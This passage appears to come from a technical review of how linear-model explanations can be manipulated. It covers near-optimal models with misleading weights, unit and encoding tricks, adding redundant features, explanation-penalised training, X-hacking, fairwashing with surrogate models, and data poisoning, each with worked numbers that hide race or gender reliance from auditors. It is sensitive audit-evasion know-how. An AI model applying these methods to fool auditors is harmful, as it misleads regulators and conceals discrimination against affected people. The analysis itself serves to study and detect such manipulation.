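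With squared loss, ΔᵀHΔ is also the average squared change in the score, so a model whose loss is within ε of the minimum changes scores by at most √(2ε) in root mean square. In the example at ρ = 0.95, this limit is 0.16, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the outcome. An attacker who starts from the best-fitting weights and keeps the loss low therefore keeps most predictions close too, and could pass a patient-by-patient comparison that allows small differences.

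Logistic regression behaves similarly. If most patients have a risk near 50%, H is about a quarter of the matrix above, so the same change in weights raises the loss about a quarter as much. At ρ = 0.95, moving a weight by 0.5 multiplies or divides the feature's odds ratio by 1.65 but raises the average log-loss by only about 0.003. For comparison, a model that gives everyone a risk of 50% has a log-loss of 0.69.

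### What differs for the linear SVM

The hinge loss has no useful Hessian on a finite set of records. It consists of two straight pieces that meet at ys = 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at that corner, where it does not exist. A change in the weights leaves the total loss unchanged as long as every record beyond the margin stays there and the changes in the other records' losses add up to zero.

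An invented dataset shows how much the weights can change without affecting accuracy. Every sick patient has feature values (2, 1) or (1, 2), every healthy patient has (−2, −1) or (−1, −2), and the four kinds are equally common. The correlation between the features is 0.8. With a small penalty, a linear SVM learns the weights (⅓, ⅓) and a constant of 0, which put every patient exactly on the margin. Changing the weights to (3, −1) gives the sick patients scores of 5 and 1 and the healthy ones −5 and −1. The hinge loss is still zero and every label is still correct, but the negative weight makes the second feature seem to protect against the disease.

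Only the penalty distinguishes the two models, since the sum of squared weights rises from 0.22 to 10. If an auditor checks the full training objective, including λ‖w‖², convexity guarantees that every weight is within √(ε/λ) of its optimum. This guarantee does not hold if the auditor checks only hinge loss or accuracy.

Real classes usually overlap, so many records lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of it. Changing the weights pushes some of them across the corner in the loss, and the average loss rises. With many records, these small kinks add up to a nearly smooth curve, so the ellipsoid is again a reasonable approximation. Its curvature comes almost entirely from records close to the margin.

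Another way to change the weights without affecting accuracy is to rescale them. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes no label, as with the doubled diabetes model, so users who see only an SVM's labels would notice nothing. Rescaling changes the hinge loss but not the signs, ratios or ranking of the weights, so the gene rankings of Guyon and colleagues would stay the same. It can mislead only readers who judge weights by absolute size, for instance by treating every weight below 0.1 as negligible. Dividing the weights by their overall length before publication removes this problem.

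### Sample size, noise and regularisation

More data narrows the range of acceptable weights only if the auditor's tolerance shrinks too. As records accumulate, H approaches its population value, so for a fixed ε per patient the ellipsoid stops changing. A tenfold larger dataset therefore gives little extra protection to a buyer who accepts any model within 1% of the best loss.

A tolerance based on statistical uncertainty does shrink. Substituting ε = 1.92/n, the tolerance behind the 95% interval of Coker and colleagues, gives

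δ_max = √(2 × 1.92 × (H⁻¹)_jj/n) ≈ 1.96√((H⁻¹)_jj/n)

which is the familiar 1.96 standard errors. *Resampled Confidence Regions with Exponential Shrinkage for the Regression Function* (2023) describes the matching confidence ellipsoid for logistic regression, built from the same second derivatives. In the two-feature example with risks near 50% and ρ = 0.95, an attacker could move a weight by 0.40 with 1,000 patients and by 0.13 with 10,000. If the features were uncorrelated, 1,000 patients would be enough to limit the shift to 0.12.

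Accuracy is a much less sensitive check. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained several kinds of model on FICO credit data to predict loan defaults. Logistic regression was right on 73.1% of test cases and a linear SVM on 72.0%, with a spread of two to three points across ten test folds. A manipulation that lowers accuracy by half a point would go unnoticed amid that much variation.

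Rudin and colleagues also cite work showing that noisy outcomes are one cause of large Rashomon sets. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so it is harder to tell which of two models is better.

Regularisation discourages large compensating weights. A penalty of λ‖w‖² adds 2λ to the diagonal entry of H for every penalised weight. In the example at ρ = 0.95, moving a weight by 0.5 increases the training objective by 0.012 without a penalty and by 0.035 with λ = 0.05. With uncorrelated features, the same penalty changes the increase only from 0.125 to 0.138, so it has most effect when features are correlated, which is also when the attacker had most freedom. *ElliCE* points out that any positive λ also makes H strictly positive definite, and therefore invertible. Without a penalty, the bank that adds a tax feature equal to 40% of income has a singular H, and it can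 make the weights on income and tax as large as it likes.

This protection too depends on what the auditor measures. If the auditor checks prediction loss without the penalty, the steeper curvature is irrelevant. Some moves away from the penalised weights even lower the prediction loss on the training data, because the penalty kept the weights smaller than they would be if fitted to the data alone.

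### How much importance can vary

The formula for δ_max applies to weights, but many analysts report permutation importance instead. Fisher and colleagues call their version model reliance, which is the loss after shuffling a feature's values among the records, divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss.

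Switching to this measure does not stop the manipulation. In the two-feature example at ρ = 0.95, the unaltered model has a reliance of 1.85 on each feature, while the altered model has a reliance of 1.03 on the first and 4.82 on the second. These figures are correct for the altered model, which makes little use of the first feature. They are misleading only if read as showing how much any accurate model must rely on each feature.

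Fisher and colleagues therefore propose *model class reliance*, the lowest and highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. For linear regression with squared loss, finding these limits means solving a series of quadratic optimisation problems. For other convex losses, including the hinge loss, they offer a more general search. It still gives valid limits, but when a model has many weights, the search can be slow and the limits loose.

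They applied the idea to data on 3,373 African-American and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as the outcome to predict. They used kernel regression, which can fit curves and interactions, instead of an ordinary linear model. They trained a reference model on 500 defendants, set ε to 10% of its cross-validated loss, and used the other 2,873 defendants to measure reliance.

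The reference model had a reliance of 1.09 on race and sex together, and the range across all good models was 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the reference value was 2.78 and the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Some good models therefore ignore race and sex, while all of them rely to some degree on the other three features as a group. This supports Rudin's objection that the race weight in ProPublica's model was not evidence about COMPAS itself. COMPAS may still rely on race and sex, since the reliance of good models on them can be as high as 1.56. Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on these features, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does.

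Dong and Rudin wanted to see how the importance of one feature depends on that of another. Their *variable importance cloud* contains one point for every model in the Rashomon set, and the point's coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature. For logistic regression they find the set by sampling:

1. Find the weights with the lowest log-loss.
2. Draw 500 sets of weights at random from a box around them, sized so that about 75% are good enough to keep, and discard the rest.
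3. Fit an ellipsoid to the survivors with principal component analysis, enlarge it a little, and draw 500 new sets from it, again discarding those whose loss is too high.
4. Repeat the third step until the boundary stops moving.

One test used six yes-or-no features to predict whether each of 7,214 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. Among models with nearly the same accuracy, reliance on age ranged from 1 (no reliance) to about 1.05, and reliance on prior offences reached about 1.13. Some of these models did not rely on race, while others had a reliance on it close to 1.05. In the models that relied most on race, reliance on prior offences was only 1.025 to 1.075, so the two features partly replace each other. A vendor could therefore publish a logistic regression in which race seems to matter or one in which it seems not to, and both would predict about equally well.

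A second dataset shows what happens to the weights themselves. It records whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. Dong and Rudin imagined an analyst who distrusts one feature, whether the driver had no urgent place to go, and searched the Rashomon set for the logistic regression that relied on it least:

| | Lowest-loss model | Least reliance on "no urgent place" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "no urgent place" | 1.05 | 0.70 |
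| Weight on "male" | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Weight on "with friends" | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Weight on "coffee shop in the same direction" | −0.93 | −1.30 |
| Total log-loss | 2,296 | 2,366 |

The odds ratio for having no urgent place to go falls from 2.9 to 2.0, and the one for being male rises from 1.2 to 1.6, but no weight changes sign. The loss rises by 3%, which adds 70 to the total log-loss, more than 36 times the 1.92 that a 95% interval allows. An auditor who looked only at the percentage might approve these weights, but one who ran a likelihood-ratio test on the training data would reject them as a best fit.

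Both studies fix the kind of model in advance, but differences can be larger between kinds of model. In the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found that logistic regression relied heavily on the share of revolving credit that applicants were using (1.23) and hardly at all on an external risk estimate (1.02). Boosted trees relied heavily on the risk estimate (1.18) and hardly at all on revolving credit use (1.03). A two-layer additive model, the most accurate of the three at 73.8%, did not rely on revolving credit use at all. A developer who can also choose the kind of model therefore has more explanations to pick from than the ellipsoid contains.

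### Importance across resampled data

The Rashomon set depends on which records were collected. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 records and found every good sparse decision tree for each sample. Some samples had ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. In one sample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, which suggests that a good model can do without it. In another, the same feature's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

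The Rashomon Importance Distribution averages over this variation. For each bootstrap sample, it takes the share of models in the Rashomon set for which a feature's importance is at most k, then averages those shares over all the samples:

RID_j(k) = average over samples of (good models with importance of j ≤ k)/(all good models)

Plotting this for every k gives a full distribution instead of a range. Models that are good on many samples count more than those that are good on only a few. With 738 bootstrap samples, the estimate at any given k is within 0.05 of its limiting value with 95% confidence.

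Donnelly and colleagues used the Rashomon importance distribution to look for genes linked to HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells, half with a high viral load and half with a low one. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier work had connected with HIV, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability that its importance is above zero. Model class reliance could not single out this gene because it reports only the range of importance between the most extreme models, however unusual they are, and that range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. The distribution shows how common each level of importance is.

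All of these experiments used sparse decision trees. The method also works in principle for linear and logistic regression, where the volume of the ellipsoid replaces the count of models, but the experiments do not show how much it would narrow the ranges there. The method measures a feature's importance but not the direction of its effect, so it would not by itself expose a flipped sign.

### Listing the good sparse models

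An ellipsoid describes how the weights can vary when the features are fixed. A sparse model, where most weights are exactly zero, also requires choosing which features to include, and these choices form a list instead of a continuous region. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) produces such lists for linear and logistic regression with at most k features. Each list contains the sets of features whose best penalised fit has a loss within a factor of (1 + ε) of the lowest.

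Trying every combination would be impossible, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. Liu and Lodi use branch and bound, which decides whether to include each feature, one at a time. After each decision, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the loss of all the models still possible in that branch, and drops the branch if the bound is too high. The search normally drops any branch that cannot beat the best model found so far, but to collect the Rashomon set it also keeps branches that could come within the tolerance. Processing thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor makes this practical.

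In one test, they simulated 1,000 records with 1,000 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. Ten of the features, numbers 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, determined the outcome through a logistic model. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, they saved the best logistic regressions, up to a limit of 1,000. The features that appeared most often in these models were the ten true ones, except that feature 599 replaced feature 600. The two were about equally important, measured by how much the loss rises without them.

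Nobody planned that substitution, and the data gave no strong reason to avoid it. An analyst who saw only the best model would report a weight for feature 599 and none for feature 600. If one were postcode and the other race, the developer's choice between two nearly equal models would decide whether race appeared in the published table.

Liu and Lodi suggest choosing a model from such a list by a second criterion. Using drug-discovery data on 2,300 compounds described by 89,989 features, they compared up to 1,000 logistic regressions, each with at most five features, on accuracy and on how well they ranked the compounds. A developer could just as easily sort the same list by how harmless the weights look.

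## Changing the weights of a finished model

An attacker who can edit a trained linear model, or decide how to present it, doesn't need to change the training data. The safest edits for the attacker leave every prediction unchanged, so no test of accuracy, loss or agreement can detect them. Other edits slightly reduce accuracy but work on more models.

### Units, zero points and interactions

American laboratories report glucose in mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. To convert the diabetes model from the first section, an analyst multiplies every glucose value by 18 and divides the weight by 18, so 0.9 becomes 0.05. A glucose of 6.0 mmol/L, or 108 mg/dL, still adds 5.4 to the score, and every patient's predicted risk stays the same. But the odds ratio per unit falls from 2.5 to 1.05. The age weight is still 0.3, so glucose goes from looking three times as important as age to looking a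 sixth as important.

Readers who notice the units can undo this. Standardising the weights, by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, also removes the problem because the factor of 18 cancels. However, the standard deviation depends on who is in the sample. If glucose has a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L among patients at a general practice and 3 mmol/L among those at a diabetes clinic, the same model has a standardised glucose weight of 0.9 at the practice and 2.7 at the clinic.

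Moving a feature's zero point usually changes only the constant, but it can also change other weights when the model includes an interaction, meaning the product of two features. Suppose a score contains −0.25 × age + 0.1 × age × glucose, with age in decades. The weight of −0.25 is the effect of age when glucose is zero, a value that no living patient has. If the analyst measures glucose from 5.5 instead, the same score contains +0.30 × age + 0.1 × age × (glucose − 5.5). Age therefore looks protective in one table of weights and harmful in the other, even though the two models give every patient the same risk.

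These equalities hold when someone converts a finished model or refits it in the new units without a penalty. They do not hold with regularisation. A penalty of λ‖w‖² contributes 0.81λ for the glucose weight in mmol/L but 0.0025λ in mg/dL, which is 324 times less. Training in mg/dL therefore shrinks the effect of glucose less, and the predictions change.

A developer can exploit this by choosing units that make the penalty fall on an unwanted feature. The linear regression from the previous section has two standardised features with a correlation of 0.95 and honest weights of 0.4. A light penalty of λ = 0.001 leaves both weights at 0.40. Suppose the developer enters the first feature in units ten times larger. Its values are then ten times smaller, so it needs a weight of 4 to have the same effect, and the penalty on it is 100 times heavier. After training, the developer converts the weights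 back to the usual units and publishes 0.14 and 0.65. The model still explains 61.7% of the variance, compared with 62.4% before. Readers can't detect the change from the published table, because the units are standard and the penalty was small.

### Adding a redundant feature

Anders and colleagues describe a more powerful exact change, which requires the features to contain some redundancy. Suppose there are D features, but the records all lie on a flat surface with only d dimensions. Then D − d independent equations of the form v_i·x = k_i hold for every record, where v_i is a list of D numbers and k_i is a constant. The attacker adds any multiple m_i of each equation to the score:

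s′ = w·x + b + Σ m_i(v_i·x − k_i)

Every bracket is zero, so s′ equals s for every record, including new ones that obey the same equations. But the weights are now w + Σ m_i v_i, and the constant is b − Σ m_i k_i. If the v_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, choosing m_i = v_i·(t − w) makes the new weights match the target explanation t in all D − d redundant directions. The weights must stay the same in the other d directions, or predictions would change.

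In their loan example, gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income lies between 0 and 1. The biased model has weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds taxes, which are always 0.4 × income, so every applicant satisfies

0 × gender + 0.4 × income − 1 × taxes = 0

The original model gives taxes a weight of zero, so w = (0.9, 0.1, 0). Adding 1,000 times the equation gives

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

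For an applicant with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2, income contributes 200.05 to the score and taxes contribute −200. The sum is 0.05, which is what income contributed before. Under either set of weights, a man with this income scores 0.95 and has a 72% chance of approval, while a woman scores −0.85 and has a 30% chance.

Anders and colleagues used synthetic applicants because the licences of the two credit datasets they first tried barred them from publishing the results. They also rescaled each explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1. On that scale, gender's share falls from 90% to 0.06%, and the chart does not show that the other two weights are enormous.

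The gender weight itself is still 0.9. The construction cannot change it, because gender does not appear in the equation. To lower a particular weight, the attacker needs a redundancy that includes that feature, and then large weights are unnecessary. Blood lipids offer a realistic case. Many laboratories do not measure LDL cholesterol directly but calculate it, in mg/dL, as total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol minus a fifth of the triglycerides. A heart-risk model that uses all four values therefore has an exact redundancy, and these two invented sets of weights give every patient the same score:

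| | Original weight | Altered weight |
|---|---|---|
| LDL | 0.010 | 0 |
| HDL | −0.020 | −0.030 |
| Triglycerides | 0.002 | 0 |
| Total cholesterol | 0 | 0.010 |

A cardiologist who read the second column would conclude that the model ignores LDL and triglycerides. None of the weights looks unusual.

Ordinary encoding creates redundancy too. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature with a column of zeros and ones for each possible value. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out that separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker" can both appear important, although they record the same fact. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by calculating the importance of the original feature, before the encoding splits it.

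When a linear model has one column for each category of a feature, those columns add up to 1, so anyone can add a number to all their weights and subtract it from the constant without changing any prediction. Suppose a model uses five age bands with weights of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, from youngest to oldest. Subtracting 0.6 from each weight and adding it to the constant changes the weights to −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. If the largest weight for any other feature is 0.9, the oldest age band ranks first before the change, but no age band does afterward. Analysts choose a shift like this whenever they pick a reference category, usually for convenience.

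Anders and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and curved data, some classifier makes the same predictions on the data and has explanations close to any chosen target. With all explanations on a common scale, the mean squared error from the target is at most d/D, where d is the number of independent ways the data can vary and D is the number of features. This bound is strong for images, which have far more pixels than independent ways to vary, but weak in the loan example, where d/D is two thirds. Someone attacking a model with a dozen clinical features may find only one or two exact redundancies, or none.

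### When the redundancy is only approximate

Real tax bills are not exactly 40% of income. If r = 0.4 × income − taxes is the discrepancy for one applicant, the altered model changes that applicant's score by m × r, where m is the multiple. Suppose the discrepancies average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1% of the highest income:

| Multiple m | Weights on gender, income, taxes | Gender's share of the total | Typical change in score |
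|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, −1 | 38% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.3, −3 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.9, 4.1, −10 | 6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.9, 40.1, −100 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9, 400.1, −1000 | 0.06% | 10 |

At a multiple of 1,000, the discrepancies far outweigh the rest of the score, and decisions become close to random. The discrepancies hardly matter when the multiple m is 10. If the original weights had the lowest possible log-loss, this smaller multiple raises the average loss by at most about m² × Var(r)/8, which is 0.00125.

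Large multiples also make the model fragile after deployment. If the tax rate rises from 40% to 41%, an applicant with an income of 0.5 pays 0.005 more in tax. At a multiple of 1,000, this lowers his score by 5 and his chance of approval from 72% to 2%. At a multiple of 10, his chance of approval falls only to 71%. Rounding can also change the model's results, since copying a weight of 400.1 as 400 removes the original effect of income.

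Most readers would notice weights of 400.1 and −1000 in a plain table. As an odds ratio, the income weight is about 10¹⁷⁴. The attacker could shrink the numbers by measuring income and taxes in single dollars, but then gender would have the largest weight again. A bar chart of shares, like the one Anders and colleagues drew, would hide the manipulation better.

With a multiple of 3, the weights look plausible as they are. Gender now has the smallest of the three weights, and the other two seem to make financial sense, since approval becomes more likely with income and less likely with tax. A bank could describe this as a preference for high disposable income. Only a reader who remembers that tax depends on income would combine the two weights and find that they nearly cancel. Large opposite weights wouldn't prove tampering either, since collinearity alone can produce them.

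Explanations given to individual applicants are harder to disguise. At a multiple of 3, an applicant with an income of 0.5 gets contributions of 0.65 from income, −0.60 from taxes and ±0.90 from gender, so gender still has the largest effect. At a multiple of 10, income and taxes contribute 2.05 and −2.00, and gender has the smallest effect. If the bank also has to give customers reasons, it therefore needs a larger multiple and a more exact redundancy between income and taxes.

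### Training with a penalty on the explanation

Without a near-exact redundancy among the features, the attacker has to accept a small rise in loss. The simplest method is to fix the unwanted weight at its target value and refit the others. The attacker can also work without knowing the outcomes. For example, a vendor who has the model and some unlabelled patient records can predict the unwanted feature from the others by linear regression, then replace it in the score with that prediction. The previous section gives the resulting rise in loss.

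A more flexible method is to add a penalty on the explanation to the training loss, as in the first section. For linear regression, the result has a simple form. Suppose the attacker adds (α/2)w_j² to the loss, where a larger α puts more pressure on weight j. If v is the j-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian from the previous section, the weight becomes

w_j′ = w_j/(1 + αv)

and the other weights adjust to compensate. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.95, v is 10.3. Setting α = 1 shrinks the first weight from 0.40 to 0.04 and raises the second to 0.75, while the explained variance falls from 62.4% to 61.1%. If the features were uncorrelated, the same penalty would only halve the weight, and the explained variance would fall by four points, from 32% to 28%.

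This kind of training became known through work on neural networks. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* fine-tuned three image classifiers with such a penalty. One set of tests aimed to make the explanations uninformative, for example by making them always highlight the edge of the picture. This succeeded on more than half of the images in 17 of 18 combinations of classifier, goal and explanation method. Another set aimed to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in pictures that contained both. This worked about 95% of the time on VGG19 with one explanation method, but almost never on DenseNet121 with any method. For a linear model, the loss and the penalty are both convex, so an attacker can always find the best trade-off between them.

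The researchers also checked whether the manipulation had changed how the networks classify images. They altered parts of each image in the order of importance given by each explanation and measured the effect on the prediction. The original explanation identified the important parts about equally well for the original and manipulated networks, while the manipulated explanation did worse than a random order. The manipulated network was still using the same parts of the image, and its explanation was wrong. A linear model, by contrast, computes its predictions directly from its weights, so changing the weights changes how it reaches those predictions.

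One partial defence for networks is to average the explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Fooling this defence reduced the model's top-5 accuracy by about 10%. The defence does not protect a linear model, because the explanation is w for every copy.

In 2020 Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, used a penalty to hide a single sensitive feature. The penalty was the average size of the loss's derivative with respect to that feature, multiplied by α = 3. They tested it on four datasets about income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending, where the feature to hide was age, gender, race or marital status. Six explanation methods then ranked the feature much lower. Test accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, and 7% to 19% of test predictions changed, so anyone who had kept the old predictions could have noticed the change.

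Some of the networks had no hidden layers, which makes them equivalent to logistic regression, but the main results average over networks of different depths. The algebra shows what the penalty does to a logistic regression. For one record, the derivative of the log-loss with respect to feature j has the size of w_j times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The penalty is therefore

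α × |w_j| × (average probability given to the wrong class)

which works like a lasso penalty on a single weight. If the features are standardised, most risks are near 50% and the wrong class gets an average probability of 0.3, setting α = 3 would reduce to exactly zero almost any weight with an odds ratio below about 37 per standard deviation. The result is the same model that the developer would get by deleting the feature and refitting.

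Dimanov and colleagues compared the manipulated networks with networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant. The manipulated networks were more accurate, so they were still using the feature. A network's output can be flat near "male" and near "female" but change steeply in between, in which case explanations based on the slope at each person's own value miss the difference. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so if gender has a weight of zero, changing only an applicant's gender cannot change the prediction.

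The model can still discriminate through other features. Dimanov and colleagues mention, for example, that being recorded as a husband or wife reveals a person's gender. In their experiments, the manipulated networks became fairer in some cases and less fair in others, with no consistent pattern.

### X-hacking: choosing among honest models

A developer can train many models in acceptable ways and publish the one whose explanation suits them, without tampering with any of them. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with significant results. They used AutoML on 23 public datasets to test many kinds of models and settings automatically.

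On each dataset, the researchers first trained a standard random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and found its most important feature using SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values. They then looked for models that were more accurate than the forest but did not rank this feature among the top three. An hour of undirected search found no such model for about a third of the datasets. For about another third, almost every more accurate model ranked the feature below the top three. On heart disease data, some of the more accurate models associated greater height with lower risk and the original forest did not, so an analyst could have published either result.

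In a second search, Sharma and colleagues looked for models with both high accuracy and low feature importance. They found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of those. A longer search, which ran for up to 12 hours and targeted the four leading features in each dataset, found no acceptable model for 20 of the 92 features. X-hacking therefore does not always work, but trying it takes little computing time. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done it in practice.

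In simulations, success depended on how much information the features shared. When two features measured nearly the same thing, importance could be moved from one to the other without reducing accuracy, and the effect weakened as the researchers added noise. Sharma and colleagues conclude that manipulation without any change in accuracy is impossible when the features are independent. An attacker who tolerates some loss can still shift importance slightly, as the zero-correlation row of the table in the previous section shows.

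The experiments used SHAP values and a wide range of models. For a linear model and independent background values, the SHAP value of feature j is w_j(x_j − μ_j), so ranking features by average absolute SHAP value is the same as ranking them by the size of the weight times the feature's spread. Restricting the search to logistic regression would leave fewer models, but an analyst with eight optional features, three ways to fill in missing values and four penalty strengths could still fit 3,072 different ones.

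X-hacking is harder to expose than an edited table of weights. An auditor cannot see the other 3,071 models, and repeating the published procedure on the same data will give the published weights, because they minimise the stated training objective.

### Fairwashing

Sometimes a black box makes the decisions and the linear model only explains them. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. They imagine a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a simple stand-in that mostly agrees with the black box but looks fairer. Their algorithm, LaundryML, lists many candidate stand-ins and lets the company choose one. Each candidate is a chain of if-then rules rather than a set of weights, and the search penalises unfairness, length and disagreement with the black box.

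In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack with logistic regression, rule lists and decision trees as stand-ins. They trained four kinds of black box on data about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit default. They fitted the stand-ins to the black boxes' predictions while limiting the difference in the stand-ins' outcomes between two groups, such as men and women. The logistic regressions could be less than half as unfair as the black box and still agree with it on more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of people in the four datasets.

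High agreement between a stand-in and a black box is little reassurance, because the stand-in can hide much of a bias by changing few predictions. In the income data, the black boxes predicted a high income for men about 17 percentage points more often than for women. If a third of the people are women, a stand-in could halve this gap by changing the prediction from low to high for 8.5% of the women. Those women are about 2.8% of everyone, so a stand-in that matched the black box on everyone else would still have about 97% agreement.

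An auditor who tested the stand-in on new people would probably not catch the company, because the trade-off between agreement and unfairness was similar on people the attack had not used. The stand-ins also agreed with black boxes they were not built for. In one case, a logistic regression agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of people, and with three other black boxes on 93% to 95%.

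The attack limits the gap in the stand-in's predictions but not the size or sign of its weights. A logistic regression might achieve a small gap by giving women a positive weight that offsets lower scores from occupation or working hours. A reader of the table could then think the company favours women. A company that wants the table itself to look harmless would need to combine this attack with one of the penalties above.

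### Changing how features are encoded

Hwang and colleagues studied routine analyst choices, such as grouping ages into bands or merging small racial categories. They trained boosted trees on census survey data from Virginia and measured importance with SHAP. In some experiments they retrained the model on the new encoding, and in others they kept the model fixed and changed only the data that the auditor would use to explain it.

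With the model fixed, grouping ages into 12 bands cut the importance of age for one person from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth place. Searching for the best band boundaries usually hid age better than using equal bands. In at least 88% of cases, the new explanation still added up to the class the model had originally predicted. When the model predicted public health insurance, merging white and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the explanation still matched the original class in about 98% of cases.

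Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found smaller effects with a random forest and ordinary age bands. Banding changed the predicted class for 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of them, the class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than rerunning SHAP on the same data would normally produce. But the three leading features typically stayed the same. With LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it, the change in age's weight exceeded the normal variation between runs in only two of six settings.

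The different designs may explain much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues searched for damaging boundaries, while Patel used equal-width bands and bands with equal numbers of people. Hwang and colleagues also report that age moved by as many as 20 places in some rankings when they retrained the model. Their income data has only eight features, so a move that large is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Patel ranked 12 whole features, so none could move more than 11 places.

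Patel also proves that, for the version of SHAP used in the study, banding the inputs to a fixed model gives exactly the same result as explaining the unchanged model with altered ages for both the person and the background group. In the diabetes model, suppose an auditor receives data in which everyone under 65 is listed as 46 and the average age is still 50. Age then contributes −0.12 instead of +0.30 to the 60-year-old patient's score, so it seems to lower the patient's risk. The calculated risk falls from 31% to 23%, but the predicted class stays the same, so a check that compares only classes would pass. The weight on age stays at 0.3, so this attack changes individual explanations but not the table of weights.

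Retraining on a new encoding changes the table of weights. If a logistic regression gives white applicants a weight of 0.5 and Black applicants −0.5, merging them into one category gives both groups the same weight. Where postcode or occupation is correlated with race, retraining will shift some of the difference between the groups onto those features. The new table lists a small weight for race and larger weights for features that few readers would question.

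## Changing the weights by adding or altering training data

An attacker who cannot alter the finished model may still be able to change its training data. The analyst then trains the model correctly and publishes its actual weights. As with X-hacking, retraining on the same data does not expose the manipulation.

Much of the research on data poisoning concerns attackers who want wrong predictions. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), for example, describes poisoning attacks on linear regressions fitted to health-care, loan and real-estate data, and proposes a robust fitting method as a defence. An attacker who wants a misleading explanation instead chooses target weights and looks for the smallest change to the data that makes training produce them. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015)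 formulates the problem this way and applies the formulation to linear regression, logistic regression and SVMs.

The smallest change to the data that produces a desired weight depends on how one measures the change. Over the twentieth century, the number of days per year on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen fell by about 0.1 a year. Suppose someone wants a regression of this number on the year to have a slope of zero. If they minimise the sum of squared changes, they add 0.1 × (year − middle year) to each year's count. No count changes by more than about five days, which is hard to see on a graph. If they minimise the total number of days altered, they change only the first or last year's count, by about 170 days, which is easy to see.

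### One added record

For linear regression, the effect of an added record has an exact formula. Let the rows of X be the honest records and y their outcomes. Least squares gives weights β₀ that satisfy XᵀXβ₀ = Xᵀy. If the attacker adds a record with features x₀ and outcome y₀, the new weights β̂ satisfy

(XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)β̂ = Xᵀy + x₀y₀

Subtracting (XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)β₀ from both sides leaves

(XᵀX + x₀x₀ᵀ)(β̂ − β₀) = x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀)

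The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after someone adds a product such as x₀x₀ᵀ to it. Applying it here gives

β̂ = β₀ + A x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ₀)/(1 + x₀ᵀA x₀), where A = (XᵀX)⁻¹

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) builds its attacks on this equation. The bracket in the numerator is the record's residual, the gap between its outcome and the honest model's prediction. A record with zero residual leaves the weights unchanged, however extreme its features are. The vector A x₀ sets the direction the weights move, and the denominator dampens the effect of extreme feature values.

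With one feature, suppose XᵀX = 100 and β₀ = 0.2, and the attacker adds the point (5, −5). The honest model predicts 1 for this point, so the residual is −6. The numerator is 0.01 × 5 × (−6) = −0.3, the denominator is 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.25, and

β̂ = 0.2 − 0.3/1.25 = −0.04

One added record has made a positive weight negative. If the feature is standardised, XᵀX = 100 corresponds to 100 clean records, and the added point is five standard deviations from the mean. Ten less extreme records at (1.5, −1.5) would have almost the same effect, giving a weight of −0.02. With 1,000 clean records, the single point at (5, −5) would lower the weight only to 0.17.

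The predictions get worse in this example because the model has no other feature to take over the lost weight. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the unpoisoned model explains 4% of it, while the poisoned model does slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone.

### Poisoning without losing accuracy

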